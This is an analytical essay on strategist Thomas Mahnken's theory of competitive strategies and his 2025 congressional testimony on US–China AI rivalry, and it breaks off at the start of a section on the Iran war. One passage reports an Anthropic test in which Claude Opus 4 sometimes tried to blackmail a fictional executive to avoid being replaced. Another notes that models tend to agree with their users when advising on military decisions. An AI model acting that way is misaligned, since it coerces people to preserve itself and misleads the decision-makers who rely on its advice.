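# Thomas Mahnken on AI in US–China military competition

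## Mahnken's career and theory of long-term military competition

Thomas G. Mahnken is an American strategist and historian of military technology who heads the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a defence research institute in Washington. He mainly studies how great powers compete in peacetime, especially through the weapons they buy and how their rivals respond. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now part of that subject because the armed forces of the United States and China both want it. Mahnken has written little about AI itself, and most of his views on it follow from older ideas that American strategists developed with the Soviet Union in mind. He and others later applied those ideas to China.

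In June 2025, Mahnken was one of three witnesses at a House of Representatives committee hearing on AI and China. The others were Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and Mark Beall, who had helped launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. Mahnken told the members that the United States and China were in a long-term "techno-security competition". According to the transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2025), the chairman, John Moolenaar, described the rivalry with China as a new Cold War and explained the choice of witnesses by saying that Congress needed "insights from both technologists and historians". Mahnken, who has studied the first Cold War, is more careful about the comparison. *A Framework for Examining Long-Term Strategic Competition Between Major Powers* (Mahnken, 2017) cautioned that analogies with the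 US–Soviet competition can mislead.

Mahnken earned his master's degree and doctorate at Johns Hopkins University's School of Advanced International Studies (SAIS), where he is also a senior research professor. CSBA's own biography of him, *Thomas G. Mahnken*, describes a career alternating between scholarship and government. He worked on the Gulf War Air Power Survey, the official study of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, and in the Office of Net Assessment, a small Pentagon office that studied long-run military balances. From 2006 to 2009 he was Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense for Policy Planning and helped write the 2008 National Defense Strategy. He also served 24 years as a Navy Reserve officer, with tours in Iraq and Kosovo, taught strategy at the Naval War College, and wrote a history of technology in the American way of war since 1945. CSBA (2015) announced at the end of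 that year that he would become its president in March 2016. Its biography still listed him as president at the end of August 2026.

### Competitive strategies

The theory goes back to Andrew Marshall, who ran the Office of Net Assessment from 1973 to 2015. A net assessment compares two sides' forces, habits and weaknesses to determine how the balance between them is changing. In 1972 Marshall wrote a paper on what he took to be a protracted contest with the Soviet Union over military strength, economic growth and international influence. In *Applying Cost Imposition Strategies against China*, Air Force colonel Kenneth Ekman (2015) describes how the paper led officials to look for areas where the United States already had a clear advantage and invest there, instead of trying to close every gap. The Reagan administration set up a Competitive Strategies Office to pursue this approach, which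 lasted until 1991.

Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's Secretary of Defense, counted anti-submarine warfare among its successes, though he was judging his own department's work. The United States was better at acoustics and signal processing and had bases close to the Soviet coast. When it put more money into hunting Soviet submarines, the Soviet navy spent heavily on protecting them and designed its surface fleet to guard home waters rather than to threaten America's.

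Mahnken has done more than most to keep the idea in use. In an interview with Small Wars Journal, he called the term "competitive strategies" redundant, since nobody would want to follow an uncompetitive strategy. He still used the term in the title of his 2012 book, *Competitive Strategies for the 21st Century*. According to a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, the book grew out of a 2010 conference at the Naval War College and has 19 contributors. The publisher describes it as a response to China's rise and the country's growing ability to keep American forces out of areas that matter to the United States.

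Mahnken treats strategy as the way a state arranges its resources to achieve its political aims against an opponent with different aims. A competitive strategy does this in peacetime, with armed force available but not in use. Strategy is in some respects harder in peacetime than in war, because leaders know less about what works, tolerate less risk, and may wait years to see results.

Mahnken distinguishes four overlapping families of competitive strategy. *Denial* aims to convince a rival's leaders that they cannot get what they want by military means. With the right purchases, Taiwan could use the width of the Taiwan Strait for denial, and he thinks that precision weapons and the sensors that guide them increasingly favour denial even for small states. *Cost imposition* aims either to make success so costly that the rival prefers accommodation, or to get the rival to spend its money on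 things that harm no one. Mahnken (2014) had already described cost imposition at more length in *Cost-Imposing Strategies*, written for a series on maritime strategy in Asia.

A state can also attack a rival's strategy by giving the rival's leaders reason to doubt that their preferred way of fighting will work. The US Army and Air Force did this with AirLand Battle, a doctrine of the 1970s and 1980s that exploited the Soviet need to plan operations in detail in advance. China has since done the same to the United States. Its weapons for keeping US ships and aircraft at a distance undermine American confidence in a method of projecting power that dates from the Second World War.

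The last family of strategies attacks the rival's political system by trying to influence its factions. Mahnken's example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's 1983 plan for a missile shield. Drawing on David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009), he suggests that the announcement first strengthened Soviet leaders who wanted a high-technology contest in space, then discredited them when they could not produce the weapons.

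A competitive strategy can look like an ordinary arms race because in both cases two states keep buying weapons while watching each other. In an arms race, each side answers the other, often in kind, and both may end up poorer and no safer. Cost imposition, by contrast, requires a lopsided exchange. Ekman makes this distinction more precise with a scale that runs from acquiescence, through accepted and efficient competition, to competitive strategy and finally cost imposition. A choice ranks higher the more military advantage it brings for each unit of cost or hardship borne by the side that makes it. Ekman thinks most military rivalries stay in the middle of the scale, and he calls cost imposition the "holy grail", partly because it is rarely achieved.

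Deterrence is a narrower idea than competitive strategy. It aims to stop a rival from doing a particular thing, such as invading a neighbour. Competitive strategies can deter, and denial and cost imposition often do, but they can also succeed by getting a rival to do something, such as fill its territory with missiles that are only useful for air defence. A government might therefore deter its opponent for decades while still losing ground to it.

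Mahnken insists that a strategy needs a particular opponent, and enough information about that opponent's aims and weaknesses to make a decent guess at its reaction. Rivals are also bureaucracies with limited budgets and their own preferences, so they often respond less sensibly than a single rational decision-maker would. For planning, he recommends thinking in three moves. One side acts, hoping to draw a certain response. The other side responds, perhaps late or in an unexpected way, and reveals something about itself. The first side then uses what it has learned to make a better second move.

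### American bombers and Soviet air defences

In the standard example, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara argued in January 1966 for buying bombers, partly because of the burden they would place on the Soviet Union. The United States could build good aircraft, train good crews, and fly from bases at home and abroad, so it could attack from many directions. It also led in radar and navigation. The Soviet Union had a very long border and, in Ekman's word, a "paranoia" about what might cross it.

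By Ekman's account, the Soviet Union responded with more than 10,000 surface-to-air missile systems, tens of thousands of anti-aircraft guns, a great many radars, and at least 15 major types of aircraft, many of them interceptors with no other use. He quotes one estimate that the Soviet Union spent $120 billion on the missiles alone to protect a 12,000-mile border, or about $10 million a mile. The case appeals to strategists because an interceptor that can only shoot down bombers over Soviet soil is no threat to West Germany. It also fits Mahnken's three moves neatly. The United States built bombers, the Soviet Union built a vast system of radars and missiles to stop them, and the United States then developed stealth aircraft, which are hard for such radars to detect.

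It is much harder to establish that the bombers caused the spending, and this is the main objection to the whole approach. The Soviet Union had good reasons of its own to defend its airspace. A Soviet missile had shot down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960, more than five years before McNamara made his argument, though earlier American bombers may have prompted that missile too. Ekman also reports that Soviet military spending exceeded American by 50 percent in the decade before the Pentagon formally took up competitive strategies. A government spending that much on its military would surely have bought a good deal of air defence without the bombers.

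The strategy should be judged by the extra spending it caused on each side. Suppose, for illustration, that the Soviet Union would have spent $90 billion of the $120 billion even if the United States had built no new bombers. The bombers then caused $30 billion in extra Soviet spending, and the strategy paid off only if they added less than that to American spending. Nobody can observe what the Soviet Union would have spent without the new bombers. Ekman's account also gives no figure for what the American bombers cost, so it shows that the Soviet Union spent a lot but not that the bombers cost it more than they cost the United States.

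Even the kind of strategy at work can be unclear. Ekman cites the Strategic Defense Initiative as a case in which the Soviets seem to have *acquiesced*, or declined to compete. Mahnken says they competed at first and failed. Both accounts make the American plan look effective, so the theory may be hard to test.

Officials can abuse an idea this loose. Ekman's longer paper, which Brookings published in 2014, opens with a Pentagon budget review in which he had to compare two fighter programmes. One was plainly more capable for its cost. A colleague defended the other by saying it would "impose costs" on an adversary. Ekman conceded, though he admits he did not understand the argument.

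Mahnken's framework does contain a reply, because money is only one of his measures of success. A good strategy should also widen one's own options, narrow the rival's, and leave the rival reacting to moves it did not choose. Historians can often judge these things without knowing what the Soviet Union would have spent if there had been no bombers. McNamara also gave the Soviet burden as only part of his case. The United States wanted bombers anyway, for nuclear deterrence among other purposes, so imposing a cost on the Soviet Union may have added little expense. And the prediction came before much of the spending, which gives it some weight.

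Researchers have also tried to reduce the guesswork. *Development and Analysis of Military Cost-Imposing Actions* (2024) sets out a method for estimating how much a rival would have to change its forces over a long period to stay as effective after the other side fields a new system. Such an estimate helps planners compare options, but it cannot determine what a government with its own factions and fears will choose to do. The theory seems a sensible way to choose between weapons that a country already wants for other reasons, but not a good reason to buy one it would not otherwise want.

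China is a richer opponent than the Soviet Union was. In 2012, by the figures Ekman uses, the United States spent $646 billion on defence, or 4.2 percent of its economy, while China spent about $180 billion, or 2 percent. But American forces have duties all over the world. By one estimate, only 35 percent of the Pentagon's budget, about $226 billion, went to forces that could take part in a war with China, which is much closer to China's total. China also had more room to raise its spending. Mastro and Chase compared the two countries' military aviation and concluded that cost-imposing strategies may not favour the United States in that field.

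Mahnken wrote in 2017 that the United States had recently performed poorly by his own measures, since rivals were imposing costs on it and it had lost the initiative in several areas. He thought its position was more like that of the 1950s than the 1980s, with its long-term strategy still at an early stage.

### The defence commissions of 2018 and 2024

AI does not appear in that 2017 framework. It comes into Mahnken's work partly through two commissions that Congress set up to review the National Defense Strategy, the Pentagon's main planning document. He served on both, the first for the 2018 edition and the second for the 2022 edition. He put his name to their reports, but these reflect what the members could agree on and may differ from what he would have written alone.

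The 2018 panel, the National Defense Strategy Commission, warned that American military advantages were eroding and that without urgent action the damage "could be devastating". It recommended raising the basic defence budget by 3 to 5 percent a year above inflation. It also found a lack of new thinking about how to fight, while Chinese and Russian forces were improving. The second panel, the Commission on the National Defense Strategy, reported in July 2024 that many of the first panel's recommendations had not been carried out and that the situation was worse.

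The 2024 report is more specific about technology. It describes AI and autonomous systems as "fundamentally changing modern warfare" and recommends that the armed forces build them into their operational concepts, the plans for how units will fight together. The commissioners thought AI could speed up decisions and help close gaps between the services and between the United States and its allies. They concluded from the war in Ukraine that the Pentagon must quickly adopt AI-enabled capabilities, swarms of cheap drones and electronic warfare, among other things.

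The Commission on the National Defense Strategy saw a problem in the Pentagon's loss of control over where such technologies come from. American defence spending paid for 36 percent of the world's research and development in 1960, but only 3.1 percent in 2019. Private companies lead in 11 of the 14 technologies that the Pentagon regards as critical, yet venture-backed firms won less than 1 percent of the $411 billion in contracts that the department awarded in fiscal year 2023. The commissioners repeated a 2018 diagnosis by the Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside advisers, that the Pentagon has plenty of innovation to draw on but is bad at adopting it.

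Most of their recommendations therefore concern purchasing. The Pentagon should describe the military problem it wants solved and let companies propose the technology, instead of writing detailed specifications. It should separate software from hardware and use open standards, so that it can update one without replacing the other. It should be more willing to end failing programmes. It has dozens of offices for promoting innovation, so many that they confuse both the department and its suppliers, and the commission wanted it to choose the best and fund them properly. Each new system should have a user, normally one of the armed services, that will pay for it after trials. The report also recommended that the Secretary of Defense set up a team, with Congress involved, to turn the many existing reform proposals into a plan.

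The commission's findings were unanimous, and its chair, Jane Harman, was a former Democratic congresswoman, but it was less independent of Mahnken's institute, CSBA, than a reader might suppose. CSBA's *In the News* lists the vice chair, Eric Edelman, as a counsellor to CSBA, and two other commissioners as members of its board or council. With Mahnken, that makes four of the eight commissioners. The report also cites a study that Mahnken co-wrote when it explains why operational concepts matter, and its advice to seek "asymmetric advantages" rather than match rivals weapon for weapon is very close to the doctrine of the 1980s. Agreement between the commission and CSBA should therefore not count as two independent judgements. On AI, the report relies more on judgement than measurement. The commissioners held many meetings with officials, officers and executives, and they looked at Ukraine,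 but they did not try to estimate how much difference AI would make in a war with China.

The commission also praised some of the Pentagon's work. The Defense Innovation Unit, which the Pentagon founded in 2015 to bring in commercial technology, had produced more than 80 prototypes, 52 of which had led to products that reached the armed forces. Replicator, a programme to field thousands of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, had deliberately bypassed the normal planning and buying process, but had needed the personal attention of Kathleen Hicks, the Deputy Secretary of Defense. The commission asked the Pentagon to document how this had worked so that similar programmes would not need a deputy secretary's intervention.

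## How Mahnken thinks the United States could win or lose the AI competition

At the hearing on 25 June 2025, Mahnken had a few minutes to apply his ideas about long-term competition to AI. His written statement, *Testimony Before Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party* (Mahnken, 2025), is less than three pages long. He delivered it almost word for word, then answered questions alongside Clark and Beall.

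Mahnken began by describing the competition over AI as "vast" and without clear boundaries, and said it would affect civilian life as well as the military. He thought it difficult, perhaps impossible, to predict how the technology will develop, when people will adopt it, or what effects it will have.

Mahnken then argued that the two countries innovate differently. American innovation, he wrote, works best when private firms have a free hand. The government helps by regulating where necessary and by sending a "demand signal", a clear commitment to buy or use a technology, which leads firms to build it. He described China as a "fast follower" that advances by absorbing and improving what others invent. He also expected the Communist Party to use AI to tighten its control over a low-trust society, and companies in high-trust America to use it to make individuals more effective. His two footnotes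 support the claims about innovation, but he gave no evidence for the claim about trust.

Mahnken advised the United States to build on its own strengths, since "we will never out-authoritarian the authoritarians." The United States starts ahead, but he saw two ways it could lose. Americans might "take counsel of our fears" and slow down until China overtakes them, or they might carelessly let China take their innovations and data. He therefore thought the country needed a defence that restricts some data and counters Chinese efforts to obtain it. He also wanted an offence, in the form of a strong demand signal for AI in areas vital to security and the economy.

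Much of this comes from competitive strategies, though Mahnken did not use the term. He compared the lasting habits of two rivals, told the stronger innovator to keep innovating, and asked how to sustain an advantage while the other side adapts. But he left out the idea of imposing costs on a rival. He named no measure that would do this to China, as strategists think American bombers did to the Soviet Union, and did not say what the United States should do next when China responds. He called China dependent on foreign technology but did not suggest exploiting this obvious weakness, even though China would have to pay to replace each import it lost.

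Mahnken did not say what winning would mean. He seems to have had in mind an open-ended competition in which the aim is to stay ahead. Others in the room were thinking of a race. Representative Ritchie Torres said that the first country to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would probably be the superpower of the century. Beall thought there were two races: the familiar contest for commercial and military advantage, and a race towards superintelligence, which he called "humanity against time" because people might lose control of what they build. Mahnken's argument suits the familiar contest, but it is much less useful if superintelligence gives the first country to build it a permanent lead, or if nobody can control it.

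### Export controls and the nuclear comparison

Moolenaar asked what the United States should learn from its Cold War controls on nuclear technology. Mahnken, whose first defence job was on export controls, called them "extremely important" but not sufficient, because China and others will improve with time. He said nuclear controls slowed the spread of weapons because the technology was well defined, few people understood it, and governments restricted the materials from the start. Even so, he said, North Korea and Iran had reached or passed the nuclear threshold.

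Mahnken did not say how far this lesson applies to AI, but his opening suggests that much of it does not. A technology with no clear boundaries is hard to put on a control list, and many people already know how to build AI models. Advanced chips are the best candidate for nuclear-style controls. Torres pointed out that ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips and that TSMC leads in manufacturing them. Clark said that the competition "fundamentally runs on compute", or computing power, and that China was years from matching those two firms. But Beall cited an estimate by two research institutes that smugglers had brought about 100,000 advanced chips, worth about $2 billion, into China in the previous year.

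The defence Mahnken described was mostly about data, which is harder to guard than chips. His opening statement did not mention chips. When Representative Nathaniel Moran asked what the country was failing to do that it absolutely must, Mahnken said the government should try harder to slow China down. He referred to measures already passed or under consideration but did not pick one.

Mahnken's earlier work gives a reason for caution about technology controls. In *The Decisive Decade* (2023), Tai Ming Cheung, a specialist on Chinese defence innovation, and Mahnken compared how the two countries develop military and dual-use technology. They recount that the Soviet Union abruptly withdrew its technical help from China in the 1960s, which badly hurt China's young defence industry but also forced the country to do more for itself. America and Europe ended military cooperation after the Tiananmen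 Square crackdown of 1989. Chinese officials therefore have practice in limiting the damage from such breaks. Cheung and Mahnken still expected a technological break to hurt China's defence sector far more than America's, which is a fair argument for controls. But controls may also speed up original Chinese innovation, which would make them less useful.

Clark gave Moran a different answer, naming electricity first and then compute. According to Torres, China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, while the United States added a little over 50. Neither of Mahnken's two ways to lose covers a country that could guard its secrets and regulate lightly but still fall behind because it cannot power its data centres. Mahnken did expect enemies to target data centres, which are large and valuable, and he thought past revolutions in information would suggest the same.

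### Markets, regulation and the demand signal

When Representative Neal Dunn asked what serious mistakes Congress might make, Mahnken's first answer was "just to let the free market rule". He recalled a line he attributed to Lenin, that capitalists would sell communists the noose to hang them with. He then warned against overregulation. Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race* quoted the warning about regulation but not the one about markets, which made him sound more supportive of free markets than he had been.

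Mahnken says little in the testimony about how to create a demand signal, but he and Cheung said more about why the Pentagon sends such a weak one. Its purchasing system is rigid and gives companies few reasons to take risks. By the late 2010s the five largest American technology companies were spending ten times as much on research and development as the five largest defence contractors, which made the government the more dependent side in its relationship with the technology companies. In 2021 the Pentagon started a fund for young hardware companies with $15 million a year, while a comparable British fund invested $137 million.

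They were also cautious about a popular claim by a former Pentagon research chief that the United States took 16 years to turn an idea into a working capability, while China could sometimes do it in under seven. Cheung had checked four major Chinese weapons programmes and found that they took between 11 and 18 years.

On this evidence, the Pentagon is slow to adopt new technology mainly because of how it buys things. If so, telling Americans to worry less about AI would do little for the armed forces, and reforming procurement would do more for Mahnken's offence.

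### Is China a fast follower?

China had long relied on importing foreign technology, which Cheung and Mahnken called a low-risk way to catch up. They expected China to keep doing so, but they also wrote that its leaders were shifting priority "from foreign absorption to original innovation", which is slower and riskier. In his testimony two years later, Mahnken still described China as a fast follower but did not mention this shift.

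*The Decisive Decade* rated the two systems on five factors. The United States led on three: governance, cooperation between government and private firms, and engagement with other countries. China was ahead in its sense of threat, and the two were level in leadership and coordination. Cheung and Mahnken concluded that the American system was better organised for a long competition. They based these ratings on judgement and did not say how much each factor should count.

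The tie on coordination may matter most for AI. They thought the decentralised American approach suited routine technological development, while China's central direction suited rapid catch-up and risky, early-stage work on disruptive technologies. They said the big unknown was whether the coming changes would be incremental or radical. If AI brings radical change, their assessment is less reassuring about the United States' prospects than the testimony is.

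In his written statement, *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), Clark said Anthropic had tested R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on some tasks related to national security and judged it about six months behind the American frontier when it was released. In a test of how much models could speed up the training of another AI model, the updated R1 achieved a median gain of 8.5 percent, compared with 200 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Anthropic was evaluating a competitor, but the results are consistent with Mahnken's view that the United States is well ahead.

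The gap has since narrowed. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long models that anyone can download take to match scores the best closed models had already reached. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI used a different index and found an average lag of four months since January 2026. These figures compare open models with closed ones, so they only roughly measure China against the United States, and they do not directly measure military use. Still, Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that the model scored 55 on one independent index at its release in October, above three leading American models at 53 and below only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

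One would expect a very good follower to be three months behind, so the size of the gap cannot show where the ideas came from. American companies accuse Chinese ones of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) relayed Moonshot's reply that the previous Kimi model's jump in performance came from original architecture. He added that K3.1 Pro had improved even though American firms had by then strengthened their defences against distillation. This counts against the idea that Chinese labs only copy, but a company can design a new architecture and still train it on a rival's outputs.

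"Fast follower" therefore describes China's position in late 2026 fairly well, but not the whole of its method. The label is also hard to reconcile with Mahnken's fear that America will slow down and China will overtake it. A country that only follows can catch up but cannot take the lead, and if China depends on American inventions, a slower America would give it fewer to use. To overtake America, China would have to produce important ideas of its own, as Cheung and Mahnken said its leaders wanted. So anyone who takes the danger of being overtaken seriously should rely less on the fast-follower premise.

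### Safety and speed

Representative Dusty Johnson said that safety and speed seemed to conflict, and asked whether getting safety right would make it harder to win. Clark said that Anthropic had seen no trade-off so far, and argued that safer AI would sell better, just as airbags and seat belts had made people more willing to buy cars. Johnson wanted to believe this but was not sure, and asked Mahnken whether too much emphasis on safety could slow the country down. Mahnken answered "Absolutely" twice, and said he worried more that Americans would "tie ourselves in knots" over everything that might go wrong.

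The comparison with cars works for dangers to the buyer. It is weaker for dangers to other people, such as a model that helps a stranger make a biological weapon, because customers have less reason to pay for protection against those. Clark softened his position somewhat later in the hearing. When asked about compulsory outside checks on high-risk AI, he said the question showed how hard it is to weigh safety against moving as fast as possible, and that it was too early to decide.

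Clark also made a better argument. In an Anthropic experiment, Claude Opus 4 had sometimes tried to blackmail a fictional executive who was about to replace it. Clark said nobody would want a system that occasionally does this to design its own successor, and that a country that neglected such problems would lose the race. On that view, a country can't move fast without doing some safety work. Mahnken did not respond to this argument.

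Beall said that each country's speed relative to the other's is what matters, and that the United States could regulate AI while still accelerating and holding China back. He also thought that modest federal rules might prevent a worse reaction later. He said a lax approach to nuclear power had led to an accident, and then to regulation so heavy that the country largely lost the industry. Mahnken had drawn the opposite lesson from nuclear history, that a country has to go forward even when terrible things could happen.

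Mahnken was more moderate than the exchange with Johnson suggests. He accepted that the government must sometimes regulate, and said several times that the country should move forward responsibly. Congress was then debating a moratorium on state AI laws, and he declined to endorse it without knowing the details. But he did not offer a way to tell responsible caution from self-defeating caution. This is a serious gap because he started from the view that nobody can predict how AI will develop, which makes it hard to be confident that going too slowly is the greater danger.

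Mahnken's confidence came partly from his "suspicion", as he told Johnson, that China was having no parallel conversation about the risks. Clark's evidence about one Chinese company, DeepSeek, gave this some support. DeepSeek had published no policy committing it to test its models for dangerous capabilities, and its updated R1 refused only 4 of 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons, while two Claude models refused 12 and 13. But nine months before the hearing, a Chinese standards committee had published a national framework for AI safety that listed AI escaping human control among its risks. The suspicion was therefore wrong about whether China was discussing the risks, though it may be closer to the truth about what some Chinese labs do, since a framework alone does not oblige anyone to slow down.

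The guess also affects how much one expects diplomacy to achieve. Representative Seth Moulton asked which norms should be non-negotiable in an international agreement on military AI. Mahnken wished he had an answer, but thought the world was "so far from that" because AI's course was so uncertain. He suggested that the United States lead its allies towards a democratic approach. Beall was more willing to talk to Beijing, at least about limits on superintelligence that each side could verify. Representative Jill Tokuda asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems, with consequences for everyone. She asked for written replies, but the space for them in the transcript from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party is blank.

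Clark's own company has since changed its position. In September 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about that summer and that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that work on the risks could keep up. In November, he proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He opposed a general pause. His central point was that the size of the risk depends on how carefully people build and govern the technology.

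Amodei shares Mahnken's worry about authoritarian states. In the September essay he wrote that refusing to build AI would leave it in their hands. He differs in thinking that the United States should give up some of its lead for safety. A wait of 60 to 90 days would be long compared with the 93-day lead in Raschka's figure, but American work would continue during it, because the rule would only keep the new model from helping to build its successor. If China depended on American advances, it would also have less to copy. The United States would lose the most ground if Chinese labs could keep up their pace alone and if it had to wait again with each new generation of models.

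Few people outside Anthropic seem ready to accept it. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), in the conservative magazine National Review, described a "chilly reception" for the proposals.

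## Whether Chinese commanders will trust AI too much

Mahnken also told the committee that China might believe too much in AI and start a war because of it, a danger separate from the United States losing its lead. He wrote in his statement that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, "embraces a scientific approach to military affairs". He expected it to want AI that helps commanders find the "optimum" solution to a problem. He thought Americans see war as more of an art and put human beings at its centre, which makes them cautious about new technology.

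Mahnken cited nothing for this contrast. It resembles the view of Soviet officers as rigid planners that informed AirLand Battle. But Americans rely on calculation too. McNamara was famous for trying to run the Pentagon through quantitative analysis, so the difference is probably one of degree.

### From an optimum plan to a war over Taiwan

The transcript from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party shows Mahnken developing the idea in answers to three members. Dunn asked what in Chinese AI might be strategically destabilising. Mahnken said Chinese officers look for "the perfect answer", or for a clever stratagem that will let a commander win, and might believe that AI could supply it. Americans should worry that the Chinese would "let the algorithms do the deciding for them". (A clever stratagem sounds more like art than science, so the description is not entirely consistent.)

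When Representative André Carson asked about AI and information warfare, Mahnken replied that the Communist Party won the Chinese civil war through political mobilisation and propaganda, and that it still treats influencing people and winning battles as one enterprise. Americans tend to treat them separately. An army that thinks this way would presumably want AI to predict not only how Taiwan's air defences would perform but also how its people would react to an attack, which is much harder to calculate.

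Representative Zach Nunn said China had tested a system called AI Commander that could produce 10,000 battle plans in under a minute, and asked whether the United States was ready for an AI-accelerated cyberattack. Mahnken did not answer directly, but said the Party and the PLA were betting that AI would show them how to "crack Taiwan", while Americans were betting that it would help people make better-informed judgements. He worried less that the Chinese were right than that they would delude themselves, and said AI might be a great way for them to "not win a war but get into a war".

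Mahnken gave the conclusion and only part of the reasoning. For a decision about Taiwan, the whole argument would have to go something like this:

1. The PLA believes that a military problem has a best solution, which a commander can find by scientific means.
2. It uses AI to look for the best way to take Taiwan, and trusts the answer.
3. The answer is wrong, because AI cannot do what the PLA thinks it can.
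4. *Unstated:* the error makes an invasion look easier than it is.
5. *Unstated:* the plan reaches Xi Jinping and the other leaders who would decide on war, and nobody corrects it on the way.
6. *Unstated:* these leaders want Taiwan enough to attack, and only doubts about success have held them back.
7. China attacks and fails.

The direction of the error matters because a system that made an invasion look too hard would help keep the peace. There is a statistical reason to expect a system that searches for the best of many plans to be too optimistic about the one it picks. Suppose 10,000 plans each have a 30 percent chance of success, and the system's estimates are off by random amounts, typically about 10 percentage points. The plan that looks best will then appear to have a chance of nearly 70 percent, because the search selects the plan whose chance was most overestimated. Decision analysts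 call this the optimizer's curse. The effect would be weaker if the system made the same mistake about every plan, but a staff that always acts on the top-ranked plan will tend to get worse results than the system predicted.

The argument also assumes that China's leaders would judge better without AI, but they might not. Without advice from AI, Russia's leaders wrongly expected a quick victory in Ukraine in 2022.

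If the argument is right, it also weakens the strategy of denial, because Taiwan could buy the right weapons and still not deter a leader whose software underestimated them. Mahnken did not make this connection at the hearing.

### Doubts inside the PLA

Many Chinese military writers trust AI less than Mahnken feared. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Bresnick (2024) read 130 Chinese-language journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles. People at PLA institutions wrote 20 of the 59, and people in the defence industry wrote 16. The writers worried that commanders could not see how a system had reached its recommendation, that it might fail when conditions changed, and that people would defer to it too readily. Most of the writers Bresnick cites thought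 the new technologies could destabilise relations between great powers, for instance by encouraging pre-emptive strikes. This is more evidence against Mahnken's suspicion that China was not discussing the risks.

Several writers pointed out that China has not fought a war in over four decades and therefore has little combat data for training AI. Its exercises lack the scale and intensity of real fighting. Writers at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that the military still keeps some of its data on paper. A few doubted that data could ever teach a machine the complexities of battle, which contradicts the belief, attributed to the PLA by Mahnken, that war is a science. Most of the other complaints are compatible with that belief, since an officer can hold it and still think today's software is bad at war. The usual remedy proposed in these articles was better data and algorithms.

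Bresnick chose the 59 articles because they discussed obstacles, so they cannot show how common such doubts are. He also could not tell how much influence their authors had, or what censorship had removed. The articles are also old for this subject, and they describe AI as unable to reason about abstract ideas, a criticism that is much less valid now. Chinese officers could come to trust AI more because it has become so good at other things, even though there is still little combat data to prepare it for a war over Taiwan.

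The PLA's official position is that commanders make the decisions. On New Year's Eve 2024, an article in the military's newspaper, the PLA Daily, said that AI should optimise command by "enhancing rather than replacing human agency" (quoted by DT Next). The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025) mentioned this alongside a Pentagon report that the PLA was aiming for "algorithmic" warfare by 2030.

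Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched the newspaper's articles from 2018 to mid-2026 by keyword. The number that explicitly gave the human commander the final say over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Articles linking AI to command roughly tripled over the same period, so the assurance became only slightly more frequent relative to coverage of AI in command. Because the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, controls the newspaper, the counts show what the institution is willing to endorse, and Lim does not infer what officers privately believe. Editors may repeat the point because they think some officers need to hear it.

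Other research gives Mahnken more support. Iida (2022), in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, found that PLA writers assumed AI and human officers would share command decisions. The Takshashila Institution's *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026) argues that PLA writers often treat AI as a shortcut around the PLA's lack of combat experience. The Foreign Policy Research Institute (2025) warned that China's AI-driven simulations lack the chaos of real combat. Plans that look excellent in those simulations could therefore fail in combat.

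But RAND's *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command…* (2026) found that some PLA researchers argue for mission command, in which senior officers set the aim and juniors decide how to achieve it. Mission command is close to what Mahnken calls the American approach, and it conflicts with Beijing's preference for central political control.

That preference may matter more than any scientific view of war. In January 2026 China's defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. Only Xi and a career discipline inspector remain of the Central Military Commission's seven members. *China's AI Arsenal* (Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, 2026) drew on thousands of PLA procurement requests. Lim reports that it suggests China's leaders do not fully trust the chain of command and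 may look to AI to make up for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps.

Lim adds that the purges could make some military AI less reliable, because an officer who has watched his superiors disappear has good reason to overstate his unit's readiness. Software that helps leaders make decisions uses readiness reports, logistics records and exercise results, so its output would reflect the exaggeration. Software that finds targets from sensor data would be affected much less. In its disciplinary rules of late 2025, the commission warned against "fabricated training results". Yet Lim found well over a hundred PLA Daily articles that discussed both AI and data integrity, and none that connected bad data to the purges.

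This fills a gap in Mahnken's argument, because reports that exaggerate Chinese strength would push the system's errors towards optimism. AI models' habit of agreeing with their users would do the same. In 2026 the South China Morning Post (SCMP) reported a PLA Daily warning that this habit posed a "severe threat" to military decisions. A leader who hopes to hear that China can take Taiwan might get that answer both from frightened officers and from a model prone to agreeing with users and trained on those officers' reports.

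None of this shows that Xi consults AI about going to war. Lim's case rests on incentives, and false reports would mislead Xi even without AI. AI might add the appearance of an objective second opinion. Bresnick suggests in *China Bets Big on Military AI* that central control may stop the PLA from using AI decision support well, which could also limit the damage. Mahnken's fear therefore seems reasonable, but more for political reasons than for the cultural ones he gave, since the person most likely to trust AI too much may be a leader who distrusts his commanders.

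### American targeting in the Iran war

Nunn agreed with Mahnken's warning but said the United States faced the same challenge and also had to be "clear-eyed" about what it expected from AI. He used the point to promote his bill for a single government-wide AI strategy. His reply began to look more important when the United States went to war with Iran eight months after the hearing.

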